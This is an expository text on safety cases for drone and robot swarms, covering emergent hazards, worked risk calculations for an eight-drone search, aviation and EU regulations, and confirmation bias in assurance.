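Some hazards exist only when robots interact. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapt the six stages of AMLAS to *emergent behaviour*, which nobody programs directly but which arises as robots respond to one another and their surroundings. They point out that ISO's safety standards for industrial and service robots, such as ISO 10218 and ISO 13482, cover individual robots but not the properties of a swarm.

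Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. They trace how one robot's failure can spread through its neighbours and become a hazard for the whole swarm, such as a blocked exit route, and then write requirements with numbers:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance | Fewer than one collision a day above 0.5 m/s when nothing is faulty |
| Adaptability | Fewer than 10% of robots standing still outside the delivery site at any time |
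| Human safety | Speed below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a visitor |
| Human safety | Fewer than five robots asking a trained worker for help at once |
| Environment | No more than four boxes and robots per square metre |

The limits on stationary robots and on requests for help apply to the team as a whole, so testers could examine each robot alone and never find a violation. Similar limits for a robotaxi fleet would have drawn attention, before San Francisco's blackout, to what happens when many cars stop and ask for help at once.

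Other requirements would be hard to check. For example, one requires that high-speed collisions rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. If the healthy swarm had one such collision every ten days, the limit would be one extra collision in about 27 years, which no practical test could measure.

Abeywickrama and colleagues had one safety expert review the requirements and checked all but one of them in a simulated arena 4 metres square. The arena is too small to test the speed limit properly. If a visitor stands in the middle, even the corners are only 2.8 metres away, so every robot must move slowly all the time. They did not check the requirement that people carry devices telling the robots where they are. If the robots depend on those devices to slow down, the speed limit will not protect a visitor without one.

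Abeywickrama and colleagues leave a worked example of the entire AERoS process to future work, so AERoS is more useful as a guide to what a team's safety case should contain than as proof that such a case can succeed. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) continues with the verification stage and criticises earlier mathematical models of swarms for not using data from simulations, which leaves the models' accuracy in doubt.

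### Part of a safety case for the eight drones

The top claim for the hillside team might be: "Eight drones under one trained supervisor can search this slope with acceptable risk to people on the ground and in the air, and with a known chance of missing the walker." The claim must include the chance of missing the walker because a drone that never hurts anyone can still end a search too early.

The claim holds only under stated operating conditions. Suppose the service specifies daylight, no rain or fog, wind below 10 metres per second at search height, working satellite positioning, and nobody on the slope except the walker and 20 volunteers.

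Assessors need to express "acceptable risk" as a number. In a half-hour search, the eight drones fly a total of four hours. If a drone crashes once in 1,000 flight hours, the team averages 0.004 crashes per search. Twenty-one people on 1.5 square kilometres is 14 per square kilometre. If a falling drone endangers 10 square metres, the chance that somebody is there is 14 × 10 / 1,000,000, or 0.00014. Multiplying this by the crash rate gives the risk of hitting a person, about one in 1.8 million searches.

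Each factor is now a smaller claim that needs evidence. The 300 crash-free practice searches total 1,200 flight hours. By the rule of three, they support a crash rate of at most one in 400 hours, not one in 1,000, and only if the drones fail independently. The calculation also assumes that people spread out evenly, but volunteers tend to gather where a drone has reported something, and other drones may be circling there too.

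The rest of the case goes through the hazards in the same way. A fragment might look like this:

| Hazard | Evidence the service would need | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One drone: a motor fails and it falls on a volunteer | Flight hours and motor tests | Too few hours to support one crash in 1,000 |
| One drone: the detector misses the walker | Searches with hidden markers | Few trials under the pines |
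| Interaction: two drones collide where lanes cross | A proof, and forced encounters outdoors | Radio messages that are late or lost in bursts |
| Interaction: all eight lose satellite positioning and land together | Tests with the signal switched off | Real jamming may distort the signal instead of removing it |
| Interaction: the team sends drone after drone into the same gust | Simulated losses with the no-entry rule active | A hazard that moves along the slope |
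| Interaction: everyone believes a false "clear" | Searches of each strip by two drones | Fog or dusk that blinds both |
| Interaction: eight requests reach the supervisor at once | Practice searches with trained supervisors | Supervisors who are tired or new |

Eight separate safety cases, one for each drone, would contain the first two rows eight times and could omit the other five.

Changing the design or the operating conditions can also close a gap in the safety argument, and is often cheaper than further testing. If nobody can show that the radios are good enough for crossing lanes, the service can give each drone its own height. The claim about collisions then depends much less on radio messages and more on the altimeters, which engineers can test one by one. The service can also narrow the operating conditions, for example by sending people on foot instead of drones to search under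 the pines.

### An aviation argument for swarms

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) makes a more formal attempt, applying two standards to a drone swarm on a search mission. Its first author also led the auction study. Under ARP4754B, civil aviation's guideline for developing aircraft and their systems, engineers rank each failure by its consequences and develop parts more strictly if their failure could do more damage. ASTM F3269 is a standard for runtime assurance on drones.

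| Hazard | Severity | Highest allowed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Several drones collide with one another or the ground | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion hours |
| One drone crashes out of control | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours |
| A drone loses its command link | Major | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| The team fails to detect its target | Minor | 1 in 1,000 hours |

The design places the safety monitor on separate hardware, where a fault in the swarm software cannot reach it. It works in four steps:

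1. Sensors report raw faults, such as a motor turning more slowly than commanded.
2. The monitor rates navigation, propulsion and communication as nominal, degraded or failed.
3. If necessary, it limits the drone's speed, lands it or sends it home.
4. The drone broadcasts the three ratings, and the team's planner stops giving it demanding work. It may still serve as a radio relay.

Step 4 is the main addition. Under F3269, a monitor protects only its own drone, whereas here the drone's teammates are also told what is wrong and can take over its work.

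Giacomossi and colleagues then calculate how good the monitor must be. Let λ be the failure rate of the flight computer, *C* the share of its failures that the monitor catches, and *m* the rate at which the monitor itself fails unnoticed. The rate of uncontrolled crashes is about

λ(1 − *C*) + *m*.

With λ = 10⁻⁴ and *m* = 10⁻⁸ per hour, staying below 10⁻⁷ requires *C* to exceed 0.9991, so the monitor must miss fewer than nine faults in 10,000. By the rule of three, testers could support that figure by injecting about 3,300 faults, provided the monitor catches every one and the injected faults resemble real ones.

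Giacomossi and colleagues make a conceptual argument. They state that they have built no hardware, verified no software and flown no tests, and they treat the failure rates as assumptions or design requirements. Several of the printed numbers also need correcting.

The monitor has 100 milliseconds to detect a motor fault and respond, but in the worst case a drone becomes unrecoverable after 93 milliseconds. That figure comes from applying the formula for how long a drone stays recoverable to the paper's own sample values: a 60-newton imbalance on a half-metre arm, a moment of inertia of 0.25 kg·m² and a limit of 30 degrees.

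The collision argument uses the wrong target. To justify less strict development of the swarm planner, the paper calculates how often a corrupted flight path could get past the monitor and cause a collision, and compares the result with one in 10 million hours. But its own hazard table allows only one collision in a billion hours. To meet that limit with *C* at 0.9991, the planner would have to send a corrupted path less than once in 900,000 hours, a demanding requirement for software that the design treats as untrusted. Other collision-avoidance layers might stop some of those paths, but the paper analyses them only in words and diagrams.

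The paper also neglects second failures while a damaged drone flies home. It puts their probability at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ or less and says this is below the 10⁻⁷ threshold, although it is 170 times larger. Neglecting them is still justified if drones rarely have to fly home. At one such trip per 1,000 flight hours, the rate of second failures would be at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, well below the threshold. But the invented hillside drones fail about once in ten flight hours. If every failure meant a trip home, the bound would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 17 times the threshold.

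Drone three would get three nominal ratings, because none of the three covers its camera. Similarly, the severity scale measures only the danger that aircraft pose, so if the team misses a walker and he dies of cold, his death counts as a minor failure.

### Classifying the search under SORA

Regulators start from the planned flight more than from the drone's design. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, issued version 2.5 of its Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) in May 2024. The European Union's aviation regulator accepts SORA for drone flights between the simplest category and full certification. EU law leaves search and rescue by public bodies to national authorities, which may apply other rules but can still use SORA.

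For the hillside, the main steps are these:

1. Ground risk. Each drone is less than a metre across, flies slower than 25 metres a second and crosses ground with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. That gives class 3.
2. Reductions. The service could lower the class, for instance with parachutes that soften an impact. Suppose it claims none.
3. Air risk. The drones stay below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace over open country, which gives class b on a scale from a to d.
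4. Combination. Ground class 3 and air class b give assurance level II on a scale from I to VI, called SAIL.

The level determines how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives, such as training and maintenance, and how much proof it must supply. Small changes to the flight can move it a long way:

| Case | Ground class | Air class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hillside search | 3 | b | II |
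| Drones between 1 and 3 metres across | 4 | b | III |
| The same small drones in controlled airspace | 3 | c | IV |
| The same small drones over a town with 2,000 people per km² | 5 | c | IV |

Giacomossi and colleagues assign level IV to a search over sparsely populated land but do not work through the steps. Their drones weigh more than 10 kilograms, so the second row may fit better. Level IV would follow if the researchers expected more air traffic, which is reasonable where rescue helicopters fly.

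Neither classification takes account of the number of drones. Sending 80 drones instead of eight would leave the first row unchanged, although it would multiply the expected crashes by ten and make a shared failure far more serious. The SAIL describes one drone over one kind of ground, but an authority can ask about the number of drones when it examines how one person will supervise them all.

### One pilot, many drones in the United States

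Part 107 of the US federal aviation regulations, which covers small drones, currently prohibits the hillside search unless the service gets permission. The pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone, and nobody may pilot more than one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both rules, and drone show operators rely on waivers to fly hundreds of drones at once.

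On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) published a proposed new Part 108, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It was still not law in early December 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final text had been under review at the White House's regulatory office since 10 July, with a legal deadline of 7 December. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior transport official told a drone industry event the final rule would closely follow what was already public.

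The proposal covers teams only briefly. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones "on a case-by-case basis", according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Smaller operations would need a permit, and larger or riskier ones a certificate, which brings closer checks and requires a safety management system. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposed fleet limit for a permit is 100 drones for parcel delivery and 25 for "civic interest" work, which includes public safety. A team of eight drones would fit within either limit, but these limits apply to the size of the fleet, not to how many drones one person may supervise.

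Operators would also need approval for each area where they fly. A parcel company knows its delivery area, but a rescue service learns where to search only when somebody goes missing, so it would want approval for its whole district in advance.

Under the FAA's proposal, drones on the hillside would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, such as a suitably equipped rescue helicopter. Away from airports, busy airspace and the most crowded areas, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to the drones, which would not need equipment to detect it. Its pilot would be responsible for avoiding a drone less than a metre wide. *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (FAA, 2026) reports that more than half of about 3,100 comments discussed the right-of-way proposal, and that the FAA reopened the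 consultation for 14 days in January 2026 on that subject and on position-broadcasting devices.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flying beyond the operator's sight, and industry groups complained that it gives operators who already fly this way no clear way to move to the new system.

The reporting duties could be the most valuable part for estimating reliability. Operators would report each drone's total flight hours, unplanned landings, and losses of control or communication. Public fleet records often lack this combination of failure and exposure data. Records of each flight's date, time and path would also help investigators see whether several drones failed together.

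### Machinery law in Europe

Ground robots fall under different rules. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It leaves flight safety to aviation law, so it would matter on the hillside mainly if the team included a ground vehicle. It will matter a great deal in warehouses, on farms and on building sites.

Its definition of machinery includes assemblies of machines that their makers arrange and control to work as a whole. A warehouse fleet under one coordinating computer could meet that definition, and whoever assembles the fleet would then have to assess the risks of the combination, such as two robots trapping a worker between them. The definition would be harder to apply to independently controlled robots that share a floor.

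The regulation requires that a supervisor be able to receive information from an autonomous mobile machine and stop it remotely. An outside body must also assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. These duties focus on individual machines. One supervisor would struggle to stop forty robots using a separate control for each, and would need a single command that reaches them all.

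| Rule or standard | Status in early December 2026 | Team or single vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 | Published standards | Single robot |
| ASTM F3269 | Published standard | Single drone |
| SORA 2.5 | In use | Single drone for the classification, with teams left to the authority |
| Part 107 | In force | One drone per pilot, with teams allowed by waiver |
| Part 108 | Proposed, final text under review | Each aircraft and the operator's whole fleet, with several drones at once judged case by case |
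| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Each machine, and assemblies that work as a whole |
| AERoS | Research guidance, voluntary | The swarm as a whole |

Only one entry was written for swarms, and no regulator enforces it. For now, a team's shared hazards are examined thoroughly only if the operator includes them in its safety case or an official thinks to ask about them.

### The risk of arguing for the answer one wants

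People who write safety cases usually want the system to be approved, so they may look for support and overlook contrary evidence. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases* lists this *confirmation bias* among the published criticisms of safety cases, along with poor guidance on how to argue well, dependence on a good regulatory culture, and difficulty in expressing uncertainty.

The standard example of a failed safety case is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case was recent, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared it had missed the dangers that led to the fire, in part because they assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway. They had left many hazards open or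 unclassified, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

After 300 searches without incident, a rescue service's engineers could make the same mistake and treat the safety case as a formality that explains a success they already believe in.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more broadly in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that people asked to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is. She recommended that they instead look for ways it could be unsafe, as hazard analysis has traditionally done.

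Defenders reply that a safety case can include that search. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and focusing them on the main risks, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". Engineers can also record counter-arguments next to the relevant claims in the case and leave them there until someone answers them. Recent versions of Goal Structuring Notation have symbols for this.

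On the hillside, the engineers might claim that searching each strip with two drones makes a false "clear" unlikely. If each pass has a 40% chance of detecting a visible walker, two independent passes miss him 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). A reviewer could object that a walker under a pine would be hidden from both drones. In the extreme case, the second pass adds nothing and the team still misses him 60% of the time. The engineers then have to measure detection under pines or remove the woods from the claim. If nobody had written the objection down, the 36% figure would probably have stayed in the document.

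Independent review is a good remedy only if the reviewers have the time, expertise and power to reject a safety case. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case had failed to do its job properly. A rescue service should therefore ask what its reviewer rejected. If the reviewer rejected nothing, either the case was unusually good or the review was weak.

Leveson's objection is strongest against a safety case written after the design is finished, when changes are expensive and people are eager to start flying. It is weaker if engineers start with the hazards and use the safety argument to revise the design. The Nimrod disaster also does not show that safety cases do worse than the alternatives, because a checklist written by the same people might have missed the same fire risk.

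### When the argument should reopen

A safety case describes a system at one moment, but software changes, batteries age, and operators start sending the robots to search steeper hills. *ACCESS* (2024) argues that engineers must move some assurance work from development to operation, and proposes building the system around a safety case that evolves. Its example is an underwater robot whose safety case includes a formal check of the safety controller.

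To make this practical, each important assumption needs a measurement, a limit and an action agreed in advance. For the eight drones, a few might be:

| Assumption | What the team measures | When to reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| Drones fail separately | Losses in the same search | Two drones lost within ten minutes |
| Radios deliver enough messages | Longest silence between each pair | A silence longer than the collision check allows |
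| The detector works on this ground | Hidden markers found in practice searches | The rate falls clearly below 40% |
| The supervisor can keep up | Longest wait for an answer | Any drone waits more than a minute |
| The software is the version tested | Version number on each drone | Every update |

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether risk is rising, since a year of searches might contain no collision even if the risk had doubled. Lost messages and slow answers happen often enough to reveal a trend within weeks.

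The limits need to be set carefully because rare events also happen by chance. Suppose the case claims that a shared event disables the team in at most 0.1% of searches, and one occurs within the first 200. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of one or more such events is about 18%, so the count alone does not refute the claim. A second event would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of two or more is under 2%. The service should still reopen the case after the first event, because an investigation may find a cause that the case never considered, in which case its argument did not support the 0.1% figure.

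Growth in a fleet can make a safety assumption invalid even when nothing fails. Waymo's rule for handling dark traffic lights, for example, became unsuitable as its fleet grew. A safety case that listed fleet size as an assumption would have given the company a reason to review the rule before the traffic lights went out.

A drone service can reopen its safety case without grounding every drone. If the radios prove worse than expected, the service could keep flying in separate lanes and ban crossings until engineers have repaired that part of the argument. An unexplained loss may require grounding the whole fleet, because the service cannot yet tell which part of the argument has failed.
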